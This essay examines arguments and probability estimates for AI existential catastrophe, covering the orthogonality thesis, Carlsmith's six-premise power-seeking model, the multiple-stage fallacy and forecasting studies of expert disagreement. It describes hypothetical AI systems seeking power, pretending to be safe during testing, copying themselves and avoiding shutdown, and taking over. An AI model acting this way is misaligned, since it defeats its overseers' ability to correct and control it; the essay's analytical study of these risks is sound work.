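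This defence protects the second premise largely by definition, though. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier aim turns up". This answer leaves open whether any AI that people actually build would have a final goal as rigid as the one in the example. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

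Dung offers some evidence that intelligence can be separated from values. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and the system learns to maximize that reward. Video-game systems trained this way have moved in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether developers could teach a wide range of real-world skills no matter what they rewarded. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea of separating intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This challenges the truth of the second premise, so it would matter even if "intelligence" had only one meaning.

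The word "can" in that premise needs the same care. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), distinguish a strong version, in which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, in which each combination is possible in at least one environment. The threat to the paperclips is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is safer but implies little about our own world, since the suitable environment might be very different from ours. The argument about extinction needs an intermediate version, in which a superintelligence could, in the circumstances people are likely to create, keep a goal that is dangerous to them.

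### A valid argument or a possible world

When Müller and Cannon invited comments on their paper online, a reader asked for a positive account of why superintelligent AI would not be a threat. One of them answered that they had never claimed it wouldn't be. The reader explained that critics who find a technical fault in an argument can usually describe a possible world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The author replied that the other side needed to present a sound argument, or at least a valid one with decent support for its premises.

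The reader's second request was fair, because describing such a world is the standard way to show that an argument is invalid. It is also easy to meet if "intelligence" has two meanings. In one such world, every AI with general superintelligence escapes human control, reflects on its goals and settles on harmless ones. AIs with only instrumental intelligence can have any goal, but none of them ever learns to act outside a game. Both premises are true there, each in its own sense of "intelligence", yet no superintelligence threatens anyone. Since this world only has to be possible, not actual, Müller and Cannon didn't owe the reader an account of why AI is safe.

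The author also posted a more formal version: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goal, then there is an existential risk; there is such a prospect; therefore, there is an existential risk. This version is plainly valid, but the author now doubted the second premise, because an AI general enough to escape control might not be able to have just any goal. The same objection therefore challenges the argument's validity if a key term is used in two senses, and challenges a premise if the term is used in only one.

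Another reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. The author agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. This correction makes the first premise easier to believe, whatever one thinks of the conclusion.

### What an opinion about AI risk can change

On the conclusion-blind view, whether readers expect extinction or find the idea ridiculous should not affect how they judge the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" with two meanings. A believer should admit that the argument is invalid if the charge is correct, and a skeptic should admit that the charge fails if Häggström is right that one meaning is enough.

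Even a successful charge would not show that AI is safe. Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a 0.2 chance of being sound and, if it isn't, still gives the conclusion a probability of 0.125 for other reasons. The conclusion's total probability is then 0.3. If the reader learns that the argument is invalid, that probability should fall to 0.125, not zero. Häggström puts the risk over the next century at around 10%, for reasons he set out in a book. Someone who has read that book may lower their estimate very little after giving up the two-premise version.

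A skeptic can use probability theory to assess the argument's validity before examining it closely. Suppose a reader hasn't yet decided whether "intelligence" changes its meaning, and gives the two premises together a probability of 0.8 and the conclusion 0.1. The probability that the argument is valid and has true premises is then at most 0.1. If validity is independent of whether the premises are true, the probability that the argument is valid is at most 0.125. In that case, finding the conclusion implausible is a good reason to suspect a shift in meaning.

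This suspicion depends on believing the premises. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist has already rejected the first premise, so the absurd conclusion gives them no reason to expect a second flaw. The same is true of a reader of the cigarette syllogism who has noticed that addictive things can be cheap. Many skeptics about AI catastrophe have probably also rejected a premise, and they shouldn't welcome Müller and Cannon's charge just because it supports their view.

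A reader can also settle the suspicion quickly, because the argument is only three lines long. They can write out both meanings and look for a possible world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is one, the argument with two meanings is invalid, whatever the reader thinks about AI. If the reader settles on one meaning and a valid form, their low credence in the conclusion becomes a reason to doubt the premises.

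A believer has no corresponding reason to think the argument valid. Someone can coherently give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 while having any credence in the argument's validity, including zero, since invalid arguments can have true conclusions. A believer can reasonably expect that someone could repair the argument. Katja Grace expresses this expectation modestly in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in a longer version of the argument. She writes that she may think a gap can probably be filled but not know "what goes in it". Such an expectation can justify spending a month on the repair, but not treating the argument as already repaired.

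In the online discussion, a reader told Müller and Cannon that valid arguments with plausible premises existed and that they hadn't looked hard or charitably enough. Valid arguments are easy to find. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse one with the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows, and the word "intelligence" doesn't appear. But the second premise now contains nearly everything that people disagree about. If the conclusion is true, even "AI will destroy humanity, therefore AI will destroy humanity" is a sound argument. A useful repair needs premises that people can find reasons for without first accepting the conclusion.

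One candidate is the claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, since power helps with almost anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument about extinction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes earlier criticisms, including one by Thorstad, as showing that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formal argument for the claim. Neither conclusion shows that the claim is false.

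### The same test for the distraction argument

Readers who are strict with Müller and Cannon's opponents should be as strict with an argument from the other side. Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning from a *Nature* editorial and other popular sources:

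- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
- Premise 2: If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
- Conclusion: It distracts from dealing with that harm.

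The argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues examine the premises. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, and that executives dominate policy debates because they already have money and power. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. On the second premise, they say that attention isn't always fixed and that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of problem.

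One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. His job there is a reason to check whether they stated the critics' case fairly, but their objections are about public events that a reader can look up.

Some of the objections are weaker than they look. Newsom's bills show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but they might have dealt with more without the talk of extinction. Evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew has the same weakness, since interest might otherwise have grown faster.

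"Distracts" also has a weak and a strong meaning. Swoboda and colleagues grant that the effects could cause some distraction, but doubt that it would be significant. The second premise is plausible if "distracts" means "takes away at least a little attention", but then the conclusion hardly matters. For the conclusion to matter, the word has to mean "seriously reduces the effort spent on present harms", and the premise then needs much more support. A critic who proved the weak claim but relied on the strong one to argue against discussing extinction would be making the mistake Müller and Cannon describe.

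Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether apocalyptic warnings about AI distract people from its present harms, and found in 2025 that people who had read such warnings remained concerned about those harms. According to DIZH, a digitalization programme run by Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions. For example, a minister who worries about both present and catastrophic harms may have time to legislate on only one of them.

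So someone convinced that the distraction is real can reasonably look for a better argument about institutions, just as a believer in AI catastrophe can look for a better version of the two-premise argument. But neither can use the better argument as support for their belief until they have found it.

Believers in AI catastrophe have no logical reason to resist the distraction argument's conclusion either. Talk of extinction could distract from biased algorithms even if extinction were a real danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. Believers who mark the distraction argument down because they think AI is dangerous are judging it by a claim it doesn't contain. Critics make the same mistake when they treat the argument as evidence that AI is not dangerous.

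## Carlsmith's six premises: putting probabilities on the steps to AI catastrophe

Someone who accepts that an argument for AI catastrophe is valid still has to decide how probable its premises are. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do this one premise at a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans to reach objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help them. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

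1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power (40%).
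6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of any future humanity could realistically have (95%).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 3, for instance, applies to a world where people can build these systems and have strong reasons to. The probability that all six premises are true is then the product:

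$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Adams's inequality gives only a minimum probability for a conclusion, but conditional probabilities like these determine the exact probability that all the premises are true. The conclusion could be a little more probable than that, because a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

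Carlsmith briefly explained each number. On premise 3, he expected testing to expose many problems in advance, and thought pretending to be safe was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing all its power.

These estimates date from April 2021, and Carlsmith has since abandoned the total. In May 2022 he added a note putting it above 10%, without giving new numbers for the six premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The 65% for premise 1 is probably the most dated of the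 six numbers, since it was a forecast of technical progress. A reader who is now certain of premise 1 would divide the total by 0.65, raising it from 5.1% to 7.9% without changing their opinion about how dangerous the systems would be.

### Different steps, same total

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the report, and Carlsmith published their numbers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve reviewers gave totals that ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Four of them appear here beside Carlsmith, with all figures in percent:

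| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65 | 77 | 10 | 90 | 75 |
| 2. Incentives | 80 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40 | 75 | 30 | 80 | 0.1 |
| 4. Great damage | 65 | 90 | 95 | 10 | 30 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 | 95 | 75 | 90 | 0.5 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95 | 98 | none given | 70 | 98 |
| Stated total | 5 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 0.00002 |

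Wallace and the engineer both ended at 2%, but for very different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 and thought great damage was nearly certain if someone did and the problem was hard. The engineer expected the systems to be built but didn't expect them to do great damage. Evidence that the systems were coming soon should therefore alarm Wallace a good deal and the engineer hardly at all. Their totals alone don't show this difference, which is a good reason to write down the steps.

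Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, yet he gave a total of 65%. This is coherent, because the product is only a minimum, but it means that about 21 percentage points of his total come from catastrophes outside the six premises. Thorstad's total is one in five million. It is so low mostly because of premises 3 and 5, whose probabilities multiply to one in 200,000.

The spread shows that intelligent people can read the same 50-odd pages and give probabilities that differ by a factor of millions. It doesn't measure expert opinion in general, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. Measuring that would require surveys or organized forecasting groups.

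### How blind the method is

In principle, putting a probability on each premise lets a reader assess the argument without regard to its conclusion. To judge premise 3, a reader has to think about engineering, testing and what tempts companies to release a product, but doesn't need to know whether the six probabilities will multiply to 1% or 50%. Wilson's form for students works the same way, except that it has no line for a final belief.

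In practice, the people assigning the probabilities knew what the conclusion was. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers at the start that the report was an argument that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. Nobody could have hidden this from them, since the last premise says so. Carlsmith knew it too, and he let his opinion of the conclusion influence his probabilities for the premises. He mentions two general doubts. One is that the scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The other is that he talked mostly to people who were already worried about AI. He says he tried, "hazily", to allow for these doubts in the premises' probabilities.

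Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises, arrives at 5%, and then lowers this to 2% because predictions of this sort have a poor record. The reader is counting the same doubt twice, because Carlsmith has already lowered his probabilities for that reason.

The method also makes it easy for a reader's preferences to influence the total unnoticed. Adding five percentage points to each of Carlsmith's six numbers raises the total from 5.1% to 8.4%, and subtracting five lowers it to 3.0%. Shifting only the first five numbers by ten points, all down or all up, gives totals of 1.8% or 12%. Hardly anyone could say why premise 4 deserves 65% and not 60% or 70%, so a reader who hopes for a particular answer can get most of the way there without appearing to cheat. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says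 his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### The multiple-stage objection

Honest, separate judgements can also all err in the same direction. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and concluded that Trump's chance was about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about extinction from AI, uses this as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

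He thinks people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had happened, they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who gives every stage a modest-sounding probability can make anything look improbable by listing enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that this is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust probabilities like 80% or 90%, which may be correct for a late stage.

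A made-up example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is bad at handling new technology. If it is, each of six steps towards a disaster has a probability of 0.9, and otherwise each has a probability of 0.4. The average probability of each step is then 0.5, so someone who judges the steps one by one and multiplies will put the probability of all six at 1.6%. The correct figure is 11%, almost all of it from the incompetent world, where all six steps are more likely than not to happen. After seeing five steps happen, an observer should be about 94% sure of living in that world and should give the sixth a probability of 0.87.

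Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, since the rule for doing it is a theorem. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had always been conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's case is limited evidence against his numbers, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% late in the race is stronger evidence.

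Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this criticism of Carlsmith directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step end up with a probability near one in 2ⁿ for *n* steps, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

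Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by including a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, whereas Soares's rule of thumb predicts 12.5%. The agreement between the two versions is some reassurance, but not much, because Carlsmith had already worked through the longer one and wanted them to match. Soares also estimated both versions himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was on guard against that effect.

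In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepts that correlations between premises are easy to underrate. But some claims do require many things to happen, and he gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Shortening an argument can hide how many things it requires. Where one underlying cause drives several steps, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, the premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. That seems the right remedy, and it would have worked in the example of the incompetent world. But someone has to notice the underlying cause, which is hard for a reader who is thinking about one step at a time.

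### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead start with the ways humanity might escape. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these would be enough to save us, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure.

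Here too, each probability has to assume that the earlier protections have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island to which either of two companies might send a boat. The second company's boat matters only if the first company's doesn't come, so the relevant probability is that the second company sends a boat when the first hasn't.

If each of the four protections has a 90% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. That is slightly too strong, because someone who gives each protection a 70% chance of working gets a probability of about 0.8% (0.3⁴). But 70% is a high estimate for the last protection, monitoring, which is needed only if powerful AI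 exists, nobody has managed to ban it, and its goals are dangerous. If the first three protections have failed, monitoring may well fail too.

This framework has the same structure as Carlsmith's, in that catastrophe requires several things to happen in a row, but readers judge how plausible each way of escaping is instead of each step towards disaster. Many people will assign a low probability to any specific story about the future, good or bad. Someone who gives 20% to each of four steps towards disaster gets a risk of 0.16%, but if they give 20% to each of four ways of escaping, the risk is 41%. Cappelen and colleagues see the change of focus as an advantage because skeptics then have to explain how humanity will survive. That is a useful exercise for skeptics, but asking them to do it doesn't make survival less likely.

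Soares went further and treated survival as the outcome that requires several conditions. As an illustration, he suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity needs all three, since it would surely have some chance with only two. If the chance were 30% whenever any condition was missing, the overall chance of survival would be about 46%.

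The opposite of Silver's error is also possible. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how splitting an event into alternatives can push its probability up. A worried person who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance will arrive at a total of about 65%. A hopeful person can raise the probability of survival just as easily by listing more ways to survive.

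Doing the calculation in both directions is a sensible precaution. Suppose a reader gets 2% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster, and 40% by multiplying the probabilities that each protection fails. If both calculations cover the same outcome and period, at least one set of probabilities is wrong. Carlsmith's figures can't be compared directly with those of Cappelen and colleagues, because Carlsmith's deadline is 2070 and Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years.

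### A reader who starts at 1%

Suppose a reader gives Carlsmith's conclusion a probability of 1%, then reads the report and finds all six of his numbers reasonable. The conclusion must be at least as probable as the six premises together, so these opinions are incoherent. There are several ways to repair them:

- Raise the total to at least 5.1% and leave the premises alone.
- Keep the total at 1% and lower premise 3 from 40% to 8%.
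- Keep the total at 1% and cut every premise by about a quarter, so that 65% becomes 49%, 40% becomes 30%, and so on.
- Meet in between, for example by lowering premise 3 to 20% and raising the total to 2.6%.

The conclusion-blind rule favours the first option, since the reader judged the premises on their merits and found nothing wrong with them. The probability argument is consistent with all four. To choose between them, the reader has to ask what the 1% was based on.

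The old number may have rested on very little. In *predictable updating about ai risk* (2023), Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They answer one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the strict rules this is an enormous change, but nobody would feel bound to the first number. Plenty of people who give AI catastrophe a probability of "1%" mean only that the idea sounds far-fetched. If that is all they meant, they have no reason to let the old number lower the new one, and the first repair is the right one.

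Or the 1% may have rested on evidence, such as a long record of failed predictions about technology, or of governments containing dangerous inventions. Then the reader's final probability should take that evidence into account, with Carlsmith's report treated as new evidence. Going from 1% to 5.1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, meaning that a report this plausible would be about 5.4 times as likely to appear if its conclusion were true as if it were false. That is a high standard for an essay by a skilled philosopher, who could probably have made a false conclusion look plausible too. With a ratio of 2, the reader should end at about 2%, and then has to lower the probabilities of the premises until they multiply to that figure.

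Carlsmith also points out that a coherent person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can give themselves at most a 20% chance of ever raising that estimate to 5%, and at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 10%. Otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their present one. So a reader who half expected to find the report persuasive should have been above 1% before reading it.

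However, a rising estimate isn't always a sign of an earlier mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. Most likely the passenger sees no sign, and the risk rises to 10%, as they could have predicted. A rise from 5.1% to 7.9% for someone who becomes certain of premise 1 is predictable in the same way, though a jump to 50% would not be.

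### Back-fitting

Back-fitting means changing the premises' probabilities to get the desired product, without having learned anything about the premises. The third repair, which cuts every probability by a quarter, is the clearest example. It would be an odd coincidence if the reader's probabilities for the premises about the pace of research, the incentives of companies and the moral value of a future without human control had all been too high by the same proportion.

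Lowering the premises' probabilities because of the conclusion can be a legitimate Moorean shift. A reader with strong evidence for the 1% may suspect that at least one of the six numbers is too high without knowing which, and the honest course is to say so. But the lowered numbers can't then support the low total. A reader who cuts premise 3 to 8% to keep the 1%, and later argues that the risk is small because premise 3 is doubtful, is using the 1% as evidence for itself. Someone who starts at 50%, raises the premises until they multiply to 50%, and presents the result as an independent calculation makes the same mistake.

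A reader can lower a premise's probability without this circularity by finding a reason that concerns the premise itself. Wallace, for example, suspected that people won't learn how to build such systems until they understand the goals of AI quite well. That bears on premise 3, and even someone who expects a catastrophe could accept it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. If the challenges succeed, they remove one reason for believing premise 3. They don't by themselves justify the 0.1% he gave it, since a claim can be likely without a theorem behind it. Justifying that number requires positive evidence that making the systems safe will be easy.

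Readers can also judge the dispute over warnings on the evidence. Carlsmith thought that smaller accidents with AI would probably make people more careful before a catastrophe happened, which lowers the probability of premises 4 and 5. Soares answered that the coronavirus had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that governments would still not stop the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Anyone can look up what governments did in those cases, and what they find won't depend on whether they first put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

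It also helps to ask what else a new number implies. Someone who puts premise 3 at 8% is saying that, if people can build these systems and want to, there is a 92% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones. That person should be surprised whenever a capable system that looked ready for release turns out, in testing, to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. If they aren't surprised and keep the 8%, they probably chose the number for its effect on the total. Writing down the reason for a change before recalculating makes this easier to catch, much as physicists settle their corrections before they unblind a result.

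Carlsmith revised his own estimate upwards, starting with the total. He had given premise 1 a probability of 65%, and he noticed that his overall estimate of 5% therefore implied a 92% chance that all would be well even after such systems arrived. He didn't think he would feel that safe when actually facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He admits that this could be like a fear of flying, which makes a crash seem likelier once one is on board but is no reason to expect more crashes. The imagined fear is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the 92% was a good reason to look at the premises again.

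Carlsmith did write, in his replies to Soares, that he had been thinking of revising premise 5, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may usually be one where it can go on to take over. Soares had argued that few systems would be capable of that much damage but not of taking over. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double the total to 10.3%, close to the figure in the note of May 2022. Carlsmith has not said whether he reached his figure this way. If he did, a skeptic can dispute the revision by arguing about how AI accidents would unfold. But if he raised the total only because 5% felt too low, the skeptic has nothing in the six premises to examine.

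## A forecasting experiment on AI extinction: where starting probabilities come from

A reader who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability before opening Carlsmith's report has to ask what that estimate is based on. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, has run two projects in which people with very different estimates of the danger from AI explained their reasons to one another. The researchers recorded how much those estimates changed.

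### Four months of argument

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or climate, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually well in earlier contests. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

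Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by what happens. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

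The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The second is harder to excuse, because the worried participants had spent months talking to the people they misjudged.

Some readers of the results suggested a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had many other questions to answer and had perhaps never properly taken in the case for concern. The institute designed its second project partly to test this.

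### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The collaboration took place in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The institute released the full report in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025.

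The 11 skeptics had all given AI extinction a probability of less than 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give probabilities above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how much people in general disagree.

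The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than a trillion dollars a year. Carlsmith's definition is broader, since it can include a future in which people survive but have lost all their power.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
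|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

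The median skeptic and the median concerned participant moved about equally in odds, which give a fairer comparison than percentage points. The skeptic's odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned participant's fell by a factor of 1.3. In percentage points, the concerned group moved much further. The two medians' final odds still differed by a factor of about 200.

Some of this movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

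Misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining gap. The participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

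The project was a better test of the skeptics than of the concerned group, though. The institute gave the skeptics a reading list on the dangers of AI and arranged question sessions with specialists in AI risk, and the skeptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. If either group spent too little time listening to the other side, it was more likely the concerned group.

The groups agreed about a lot, as the last three rows of the table show. Both expected very capable AI this century and saw a large risk of something terrible within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The skeptics expected the danger to arrive much later and doubted it would kill nearly everyone.

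A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project found the focus on extinction misleading, because they agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. This is a fair complaint about the headline numbers. But the groups also disagreed widely about whether AI would kill 60% of people by 2100, so their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

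### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the researchers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the best few dozen.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median skeptic put the probability of this at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, while a no would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%.

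To see how much of the gap this would close, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every concerned participant. In a typical pair, the skeptic ("Blake") put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant ("Yael") put it at 22.9%. A yes answer would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and hardly move Blake's, so the gap would widen. A no answer would lower Yael's to 19.4%. Both think no is more likely, so they can expect the gap to shrink on average, but only by about one percentage point out of nearly 23, or 5%.

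So even the best question the participants could find would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place. The questions people usually argue about would reduce it even less. For example, learning whether AI had sped up American economic growth by 2030 would not change the forecast of the median person in either group.

Explosive growth would matter more, but the participants disagreed about what it would mean. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

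Both groups also cared whether people like themselves would change their minds. The institute named five AI safety researchers, including Nate Soares. If at least three of them halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question said they wouldn't change their estimates at all. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

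This can be reasonable, because a trusted person's change of mind is a sign of new evidence. But people tend to trust those who already reason as they do. If five researchers share an assumption about how AI will behave, their agreement does little to support it, just as the astronomers who sided with Eddington added nothing to his case.

These answers are only rough guides to what people would really do. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour. They also said that new AI policies would mostly not change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI. The 5% figure therefore mainly shows that nobody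 found a decisive question, which leaves open whether one exists.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will continue to survive alongside machines smarter than they are.

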